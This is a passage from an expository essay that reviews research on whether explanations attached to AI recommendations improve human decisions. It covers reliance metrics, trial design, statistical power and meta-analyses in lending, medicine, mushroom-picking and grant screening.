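| Which sentence best summarises why the applicant got this assessment? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| How would changing two features affect the model's decision? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Would you approve the loan? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The narratives clearly made the explanation easier to summarise, but people could most easily answer the summary question by copying, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary. The question about changing features tests understanding better, and there the gain was much smaller. The gain was significant in the one-sided test that Martens and colleagues used (p = 0.029), but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Answering that question also requires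 information that SHAP values do not strictly show. Each question concerned a different applicant, so some of the differences may be due to easier cases.

The identical agreement rates show that the narratives did not simply persuade people to follow the model, which is a point in their favor, but not whether people made good decisions. Participants were asked to imagine a bank that accepted only applicants with above-average creditworthiness, so someone could understand the model's "good" rating perfectly and still have reason to refuse the loan. To find out whether the narratives improved decisions, the researchers would have had to compare those decisions with the applicants' later repayments.

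The survey also did not test whether people noticed mistakes in the narratives. A sample narrative in the paper describes an applicant as living in their own house, although the data beside it list the applicant as renting. In another of the surveys, over 90% of the lay readers' assessments rated such narratives convincing.

### When comprehension is the right end point

A defender of explanations could reply that understanding matters in its own right, as it does for a refused loan applicant who wants to know whether there are grounds to object. It would be unreasonable to call that applicant's explanation a failure just because it did not improve the lender's decisions.

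I think this reply is right for people who need to know something about the decision but have no recommendation to accept or reject, such as applicants and students. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that their findings apply most strongly to systems that teach. For an auditor who has to establish how a model treats certain cases, predicting its output is nearly the whole job. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also note that a regulator asking why someone was denied a loan may need a different approach from a manager using a model to make a business decision.

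These cases still require a test of comprehension, with questions about what the person needs to know. A refused applicant should be able to pick out a wrong fact in the explanation and say which changes would reverse the decision. Someone who misreads the lender's explanation might spend a year raising their income, apply for the same $24,000 and be refused again. The question about earning $35,000 would reveal that misunderstanding, but a satisfaction survey on the day of the refusal would not.

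The test should also cover what the model left out. In the experiment by Belton and colleagues, people who understood more about the algorithm were less likely to challenge a refusal that ignored a very high income. A better test for people contesting decisions is to show them a mix of sound and faulty refusals and see whether they can tell which to challenge and on what grounds.

A loan officer who reads the same explanation beside a recommendation must decide whether to follow the recommendation. A good score on a comprehension test is only a step towards making that decision well. A lender that gives the same explanation to officers and applicants needs to test each group on its own task.

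## Measuring whether users rely on advice appropriately

To find out how often loan officers follow wrong recommendations, a lender has to record their responses to right and wrong advice separately. Many evaluations instead record something easier, such as how much users trust the system or how often they agree with it.

### Why trust and agreement are poor measures

Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often (r = 0.425). But following more recommendations helps only when the recommendations are right. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with an AI's help. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely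 to adopt its advice when they had been wrong, but also more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Both links were weak. So we can't tell from a rise in trust whether decisions got better or worse.

People can also follow a system they distrust, for example because they are short of time, or reject a particular piece of advice from a system they generally trust. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

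The rate of agreement with the AI at least measures behaviour, but it also fails to distinguish following right advice from following wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right seven times and the user follows it seven times, so agreement is 70%. A user who follows the seven right recommendations makes all ten decisions correctly, while one who follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the right ones makes only four correctly.

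Accuracy alone can mislead too. In another of their examples, users start by following half of the same AI's advice and getting half of their decisions right. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right. Another makes them follow 90%, and every recommendation they still reject is a right one. Accuracy rises to 60% either way. (Both groups would have done better to follow the AI every time, which would have made them right 70% of the time.)

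### The two-step protocol

Schemmer and colleagues use a method from research on how people take advice from each other. The user first judges the case without help, then sees the AI's advice, with or without an explanation depending on the group, and answers again. The first answer shows what the user would have decided alone, so the researcher can see whether the advice changed the user's answer.

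When the first answer and the advice conflict, and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | What the user does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Adopts the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Adopts the advice | Overreliance |

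Schemmer and colleagues turn these into two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of right advice that users adopted when their first answer was wrong.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that users resisted when their first answer was right.

Both ratios equal 1 for someone who always chooses whichever answer is right. Nobody is likely to achieve this, since some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set a lower standard, calling reliance appropriate when the user with the AI does better than either would alone.

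The protocol suits advice that a person can accept or reject. It fits less well when a language model drafts a report and the user keeps some sentences, rewrites others and asks for another version. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest measuring how much of the draft remains in the final text, and planting errors to see whether users check for them. Counting the planted errors that remain comes closer to measuring overreliance, because the amount of text users keep, like any agreement rate, doesn't show whether they were right to keep it.

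### A worked example

Suppose a task has two possible answers, so when the user and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Out of 100 disagreements, the AI is right in 60 and the user in 40. One group of users sees only the advice, and another also sees an explanation.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted (of 60) | 36 | 48 |
| Wrong advice resisted (of 40) | 28 | 16 |
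| Relative AI reliance | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 48 | 72 |
| Final answers that are correct | 64 | 64 |

Users with the explanation adopted 12 more pieces of right advice and 12 more of wrong advice. Their agreement with the AI rose from 48 to 72, but their decisions got no better. A vendor could truthfully report that the explanation increased adoption, or that it cut underreliance from 40% to 20%. Readers would also need the overreliance ratio to see that users followed more wrong advice.

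Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives another way to read the same figures. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it to separate how well people tell right advice from wrong from how willing they are to accept advice of any kind. The first quantity, called d′, is

d′ = z(share of right advice adopted) − z(share of wrong advice adopted)

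where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ is 0.78 without the explanation and 0.59 with it. The users became no better at telling right advice from wrong, and perhaps slightly worse, though a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in 100 conflicts. What clearly changed was their willingness to accept advice.

Something similar can happen in real data when researchers combine both kinds of success into one score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but warns against reading this as evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

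### Three competing definitions

Researchers disagree on what counts as appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it objectively and found three views of what the term means.

The *traditional* view, which ten studies used, compares the final answer with the advice. Ending up with the AI's wrong answer is overreliance, whatever the user thought beforehand. The *appropriateness* view, used by another ten, is that of Schemmer and colleagues and counts only conflicts. The *dominance* view, used by two, asks whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful, and has a label for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. The same events can therefore get quite different names:

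| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

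The first row shows the main weakness of the traditional view. A doctor who would have made the same mistake alone counts as overrelying, just like a doctor who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice. The dominance view distinguishes these cases, but its terms can be confusing, because "beneficial overreliance" means accepting advice that was right.

Studies that measure "overreliance" may divide by different totals. One formula in the review divides the number of right answers that users gave up because of the advice by the number of all conflicts. In the worked example without an explanation, users gave up 12 right answers in 100 conflicts, which is 12%. The advice was wrong in only 40 of those conflicts, and dividing by 40 instead gives 30%. Anyone comparing two products on overreliance therefore needs the counts as well as the percentages.

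The 22 studies had mixed results on what improves reliance. Seven reported a positive effect from what they tested, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. Methods that made people think harder about the advice tended to help, as did second opinions. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on features or on examples under "no effect". This tally is rough because it ignores effect sizes and counts conditions such as task difficulty alongside interventions. Twenty of the studies used novices, and about half of the 22 listed testing laypeople on tasks outside their expertise as a limitation. The results therefore provide little evidence about experienced doctors or loan officers.

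Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios seem the best starting point for judging an explanation, because they show whether the advice changed a decision for better or worse. They have four weaknesses, but an evaluator can reduce all of them.

### Cases where the user and the AI agree

If a doctor and an AI both diagnose sepsis and the doctor sticks to that diagnosis, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases for this reason. But these cases are usually the majority. Across the ten datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, people and AI disagreed in about 33% of cases, so the ratios would leave out the other two-thirds.

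Some of an explanation's benefits may come in cases where the doctor and the AI are both wrong. Suppose the explanation shows that the alert depended on an out-of-date heart rate, so the doctor checks the patient again and drops the diagnosis. A good explanation should achieve this, but neither ratio counts it.

Evaluators can address this by reporting accuracy over all cases alongside the two ratios, and by counting separately how often users abandon an answer they shared with the AI when it is wrong and when it is right. They can also choose cases on which a pilot group often disagreed with the AI, to get more disagreements from the same number of participants.

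Overall accuracy also matters because the ratios could stay the same while decisions improve. Users may learn from the AI as they go, and von Felten and colleagues observed that repeated use could influence even the answers people gave before seeing the advice. If an explanation teaches users to judge cases better, their first answers improve and there are fewer mistakes left for the advice to correct. Comparing the two groups' first answers, early and late in the trial, would reveal this learning.

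### Anchoring on the first answer

Asking people to answer before they see the advice changes the task. They may be reluctant to drop an answer they have committed to, and having already studied the case, they may be better able to notice bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that anchoring partly explains why their participants adopted so little correct advice, 30% without explanations and 39% with them. If they are right, a two-step trial will understate overreliance in workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start. The trial could also make a persuasive but empty explanation look harmless, because such an explanation may have more effect on people who have not yet made up their minds.

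This is not a problem where the job already works in two steps, as when a radiologist must record a reading before opening the AI's. Elsewhere, the evaluator can add groups that see the advice immediately. These groups have no first answers, so the two ratios are not available, but Schoeffer and colleagues show how much one can still work out when there are only two possible answers. It takes three percentages: how often the AI was right, how often users followed it, and how often their final answers were right. The share of all cases in which users followed right advice is then

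(AI accuracy + agreement + final accuracy − 100%) / 2

Suppose the AI is correct in 70% of cases, users follow its advice in 80%, and their decisions are correct in 66%. Users then followed correct advice in (70 + 80 + 66 − 100) / 2 = 58% of cases, followed wrong advice in 22%, rejected wrong advice in 8% and rejected correct advice in 12%. They accepted 22 of every 30 wrong recommendations. A buyer can do this calculation with figures from a vendor's brochure if all three come from the same trial.

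The result includes cases in which users would have given the same answer as the AI without its advice. To estimate how many, the evaluator can have another group judge the same cases without the AI. If 60% of that group get a case right, but only 35% of the users who see the AI's wrong advice do, the advice has misled about a quarter of users on that case, although the evaluator can't tell which ones.

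### Errors with different costs

The ratios count every mistake equally, so they can hide which version of a system is better. Suppose the worked example concerns sepsis, and missing a case is five times as bad as treating someone needlessly. In one hospital, all 100 conflicts are patients the doctor would have left untreated but the AI recommends treating. In another, they are all patients the doctor would have treated but the AI recommends leaving untreated. The ratios are the same in both hospitals.

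| | AI recommends treating | AI recommends not treating |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 24 missed, 12 treated needlessly: cost 132 | 12 missed, 24 treated needlessly: cost 84 |
| With an explanation | 12 missed, 24 treated needlessly: cost 84 | 24 missed, 12 treated needlessly: cost 132 |

The explanation cuts the cost by more than a third in the first hospital and raises it by more than half in the second. Evaluators should therefore report the ratios separately for each kind of recommendation, and score the final decisions with the same utility function the designer used to calculate an explanation's potential value.

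The ratios also score each choice by its outcome. If advice has a 90% chance of being right and the user's own answer has a 50% chance, following the advice is sensible, even in the one case in ten where it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition treats that case the same as one in which the user had good reason to reject the advice.

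One method compares users with two ideal decision-makers. The first chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff, the user's initial one or the AI's. When those answers conflict, the second must follow the AI exactly as often as the users did, but it picks the best cases for doing so. The difference in payoff between the two ideals is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the difference between the second ideal and the users is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

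The distinction affects what a designer should change. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions and found that people followed the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Helping those users recognise the AI's mistakes could have improved their performance a lot, while warning them to trust it less would have made almost no difference.

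### Too few wrong recommendations

The better an AI system is, the harder it is to measure whether users catch its errors. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the AI was wrong and the user was initially right in about 13% of cases. A participant who judges 20 cases would therefore have, on average, fewer than three chances to resist wrong advice, and about one participant in sixteen would have none.

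Here is a rough calculation of what this means for a trial. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a fall in the second ratio from 0.70 to 0.60, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real and the usual 5% significance threshold. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 350 conflicts of this kind in each group. The number of participants needed to produce them depends on how often the AI is wrong:

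| Share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the user initially right | Cases per group | Participants per group, at 20 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (a very accurate AI) | about 11,700 | about 580 |
| 13% (Berger and colleagues' average) | about 2,700 | about 135 |
| 30% (a trial with extra AI errors) | about 1,170 | about 60 |

These numbers are minimums, because they are calculated as if every decision were independent. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, as do different people's decisions about the same case, so a real trial might need a third more participants, or more. Guo and colleagues estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded decisions and recalculating the results. Resampling whole participants would be safer, because it keeps each person's decisions together.

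Scores for individual users are even less reliable. Someone who resists wrong advice three times out of three has a perfect ratio and an infinite d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of successes and 1 to the total, so three out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. This makes the score usable, but three cases are still far too few to judge a member of staff.

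The easiest remedy is to show participants more of the AI's errors than users would normally meet. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. But participants may notice the frequent errors and become warier than they would be at work, so the trial may overstate how well people resist bad advice. Running a smaller group with the normal error rate would give some idea of how much.

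The evaluator must then recalculate accuracy for the mix of cases that users will face. In the worked example, the explanation broke even only because the AI was right in 60 of the 100 conflicts. If the AI were right in 80 and the ratios stayed the same, users would make 72 correct decisions with the explanation and 62 without it. If the AI were right in only 40, users would make 56 correct decisions with the explanation and 66 without it. Even in the first case, where the explanation helps, users would do better by following the AI in every conflict, which would give 80 correct decisions.

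## Comparing advice with and without an explanation

To measure what an explanation adds, a trial needs an advice-alone condition, in which people see the AI's recommendation without the explanation. The advice may be useful by itself, and a trial that compares people who get both with people who get neither measures their combined effect. Suppose loan officers judge 65% of applications correctly on their own, 75% when they see the system's recommendation, and 75% when they also see a chart of the reasons. The chart has added nothing, but a trial without the advice-alone group would show a ten-point gain for "explainable AI".

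The choice of comparison group can make a large difference. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 university students ten hard visual puzzles each, asking them to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The 20 students who worked unaided solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups of 20 that saw an AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. One of these groups saw only the answer, and the other three each also saw one addition, either a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. The four groups' scores did not differ significantly. If the group with written explanations had been compared only with the unaided students, the explanations would have seemed to more than double people's scores.

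An unaided group is still worth including, because it shows whether the advice itself helps. The groups with and without explanations also need to receive the same recommendations on the same cases. This is easy to get wrong when a language model writes both the recommendations and the explanations, because asking it for reasons can change what it recommends.

### The pooled evidence

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an influential early trial, included a condition with advice alone. People judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their performance. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Using an AI of similar accuracy was important because when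 an AI is far more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they get no better at spotting its errors.

In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues published an early meta-analysis that statistically combined results from only nine articles. Adding explanations to advice brought a small gain that was not statistically significant.

A much larger meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), covers 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no detectable difference to this result. This is only indirect evidence about explanations, because the experiments with and without them also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems.

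Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, gives the most direct pooled answer. The analysis covers 27 articles that report how often people classified cases correctly. Haag reports effects as standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary).

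| Comparison | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with an explanation against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the standard deviation of people's scores is 15 percentage points, 0.52 is a gain of about eight points and 0.09 is a gain of a little over one.

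Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws such as unclear randomisation or excluded participants had distorted its results. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in the high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where the effect was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

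The type of explanation did not significantly affect the result. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that the type does not systematically affect performance, but the data are too imprecise to establish this. For counterfactuals, the confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could moderately harm or help performance. Haag could not test several other likely influences, such as the AI's accuracy and the validity of the explanations, because most studies did not report them or differed too little from one another.

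Haag's analysis measures only accuracy, so readers cannot tell from it whether people ignored an explanation or whether the explanation made them accept more right advice and more wrong advice in equal measure. It also leaves out tasks in which people estimate a number, such as the house-price experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues, where highlighting helped.

### More agreement without better decisions

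Most of the studies Haag pooled tested charts, examples and similar formats. Language models can instead explain a prediction in prose, which readers may find easier to follow. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and the other half whether a student would pass a course. Each participant made 20 decisions with the help of GPT-4o's predictions and found out after each one whether they had been right.

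For each task, one group saw only the AI's prediction, while each of the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ detectably between these versions (p = 0.44). But people followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The increase with the persuasive explanation was not significant, and the extremely persuasive one did not significantly increase reliance either. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy, but the results supported neither prediction.

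In an analysis not planned in advance, much of the extra reliance came from cases in which the AI was wrong. This is unsurprising. Each question had two possible answers, so if people followed the AI more often but were no more accurate, they must have accepted as many extra wrong predictions as extra right ones. They did so even though GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, which left fewer than half as many wrong predictions to accept as right ones.

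This reasoning assumes that accuracy really stayed the same, which the trial was too small to establish. With 80 people seeing each version, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. It could have missed a gain several times larger than Haag's average.

A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, found a similar pattern among people doing real screening work. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 submissions to a global health challenge should go through to the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. Depending on the condition, screeners saw no AI advice, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

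The researchers' account of their results has changed between versions of the paper. An early version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, emphasised the kind of criterion screeners were applying. When the AI recommended failing a submission on factual grounds, giving a rationale made no significant difference to how often people followed it. On matters of judgement, people followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. This was true of both experts and non-experts.

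A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), focused more on the quality of decisions. Screeners who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than unaided screeners. Adding rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a more recent version with a stronger conclusion. According to these quotations, recommendations alone improved decisions, but narrative explanations did not. The narratives also substantially increased the number of submissions that screeners rejected but an independent expert panel thought should advance.

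The 2025 abstract and the newer version seem to differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than unaided ones. This matters to an organisation choosing between AI with explanations and no AI, because if the newer version is right, adding the rationales may have cancelled the benefit of the advice. But both versions report that adding rationales to a recommendation increased compliance without improving decisions.

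The experiment measured quality by agreement with an expert panel, not by whether the projects later succeeded. Still, the extra rejections are a concern because reviewers in later rounds can remove a weak submission that passed the first screening, but never see a strong one that was rejected. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that its screening tool halved screening time, and lists the risk that persuasive rationales will lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas.

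### Effects when the AI is right and when it is wrong

A dermatology trial shows how an explanation can raise average accuracy while making the AI's errors more harmful. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. All participants saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw an explanation written by a language model. The table compares their accuracy with and without the AI.

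| | Change with prediction and confidence | Change with a written explanation added |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Over all photographs | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The explanation made the AI more influential both when it was right and when it was wrong. The extra harm when it was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035). People with explanations still gained more overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, but the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap.

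The net effect therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. The explanation raised participants' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would reduce the number of correct decisions once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Above that threshold it would help on average, but mainly because people would defer to the AI more often. Participants would have been right 83% of the time if they had always followed the AI, compared with their average of 76% across all the versions.

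Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, whose accuracy improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant (DHInsights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). Xu and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that experienced physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong, but this does not mean that the explanations helped them. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could be valuable if it prompts a doctor to order a test or refer a patient.

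MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* presents the contrast as one between non-experts and clinicians. Expertise may well protect people from misleading explanations, but comparing these groups cannot show how much of the difference was due to expertise, because they had different tasks. The public chose between two options, while the physicians had to name skin conditions in their own words, which was so hard that only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were correct without AI.

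One trial made explanations more important by choosing problems that most participants could not solve. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, high-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered maths and science problems from a highly competitive Indian entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong by design. There were five groups of 25 people:

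| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| A full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as two-sided explanations did. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw them made as many correct judgments as people who saw both sides. The signal-detection measure d′ was also similar for the two groups, at 0.57 for traces and 0.54 for two-sided explanations, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone. These figures do not support the abstract's conclusion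 that reasoning traces, like one-sided explanations, make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are right, and that only two-sided explanations genuinely helped people tell the difference.

The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest among people who saw both sides (40.9%).

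The two-sided explanations look most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, but a hospital or lender would need a larger trial before counting on the benefit. People who saw these explanations accepted wrong answers less often, by about seven percentage points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgments and could easily have arisen by chance.

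### Trials in which explanations helped

Some trials have found that explanations improve decisions, and one found a very large effect. Cohen and colleagues followed their puzzle study with one on law-school admission questions, which test logical reasoning in words. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten hard questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six that the model had answered correctly and four it had got wrong.

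| What students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the model's explanations made better use of its right answers and were better at correcting its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. Designers would hope for this result from an explanation, and greater compliance alone cannot explain it.

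The reported size of the effect may be unreliable. With 20 people per group, the true effect must be almost 0.9 standard deviations for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and small trials that find significant effects tend to overestimate them. The students who saw only the answers scored well below the 60% they could have got by copying the AI, so explanations had more room than usual to improve scores. The paper also prints identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors, which suggests that one of them is a mistake.

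Fernandes and colleagues found no such benefit in a larger trial with similar questions. Among their 559 participants, those who saw summaries of GPT-5's reasoning solved no more problems than those who saw only its answers. The two results may be compatible, because an explanation written to justify an answer differs from a summary of the reasoning that led to it. But designers cannot assume that a written explanation will help just because the problem is also written in words.

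Cohen and colleagues' results on visual puzzles are another reason not to generalise. In the study with 100 students, people who saw a language model's explanation of a wrong answer found the right one only 16.2% of the time. This was the lowest rate among the groups with AI help, although the differences were not significant. In a separate study, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and changed little after the explanation (48.8%), but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

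Doctors may benefit too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients each from scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification of each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists were more accurate than the unaided group by 5.0 percentage points with the plain diagnosis, 2.5 with the list and 12.2 with the step-by-step reasoning.

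The relevant gain from the step-by-step explanation is therefore 7.2 points (12.2 minus 5.0). It was statistically significant (p = 0.040), but not after the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as their experience (p = 0.081). GPT-4 also diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when asked only for a diagnosis. One more correct diagnosis would add five points to a group's accuracy if it corrected every radiologist's answer for that patient, so some of the gain may have come from better advice. To separate the two effects, a future trial could generate the diagnosis and the reasoning together, then hide the reasoning from one group.

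Visual explanations can also help. In *Explainable artificial intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 328 visitors to an Austrian media art festival. The visitors walked through an artificial indoor forest with a tablet and decided which mushrooms were safe to pick, using an app that classified each one as edible or poisonous. One group saw only the classification, while the other also saw which parts of the picture had influenced it, together with example images. The second group judged more mushrooms correctly and made better decisions about which to pick. The explanations did not significantly change trust in the app, so a trust survey would have missed their benefit. The result replicated the team's earlier online study, which makes it less likely to be a fluke of the festival setting.

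### Applying the results to a workplace

On this evidence, designers have little reason to expect that adding an explanation to advice will improve decisions, but good reason to test whether it does. The average gain is small, and in several trials written explanations increased people's reliance on the AI more clearly than their accuracy. Explanations have helped in cases as varied as law-school questions, CT and MRI scans, and mushrooms, so they shouldn't be dismissed altogether, but we can't identify one format that works from such varied cases.

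Trial size is one reason for the uncertainty. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Haag's average of 0.09, and few trials come close. A finding that an explanation made "no significant difference" therefore often doesn't rule out a useful gain or a real harm. A buyer should ask for the confidence interval and decide in advance how large a gain would justify the extra reading time.

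Many participants were also online recruits or students, with little at stake and no experience of the task. They may read explanations less carefully than a loan officer who has to defend a decision, or more carefully than one with forty applications to finish. Trials with people closer to the work had mixed results. Radiologists gained from step-by-step reasoning, but primary care physicians and MIT Solve's screeners showed no gain from explanations over the prediction alone.

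The language models in these studies are older than those now in use. MIT Solve and the radiology trial used GPT-4, for example, and Marusich and colleagues used GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer errors on many tasks, which reduces the harm from following them too readily, but their explanations for the remaining errors may be more convincing. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to newer models and found no reason in the resulting explanations to expect a different pattern, though they did not test them on people.

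Artificial error rates can change which explanation looks best. The AI was wrong half the time in the false-trust study and 40% of the time in the law-school study, so their accuracy figures apply only to those mixes of cases. Using the acceptance rates from the false-trust study, it is possible to estimate what would happen with a better AI, assuming that people accepted right and wrong answers as often as before:

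| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | about 53% correct | about 58% correct |
| Full reasoning trace | about 60% correct | about 69% correct |
| Arguments for and against | about 60% correct | about 65% correct |
| Accept every answer | 50% correct | 80% correct |

Traces and two-sided explanations do equally well when half the AI's answers are wrong. When the AI is more accurate, traces do better than two-sided explanations, but accepting every answer does better than either. These projections are rough because people would probably trust the AI more as they noticed that it was usually right.

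In the law-school study, students who saw the model's explanations followed 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. By the same calculation, students with those rates would outperform the AI only if it was right less than about 81% of the time. With a more accurate AI, students would still do better with explanations than with the answer alone, but they would score higher if they copied the AI.

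## Finding why an explanation failed and what to change

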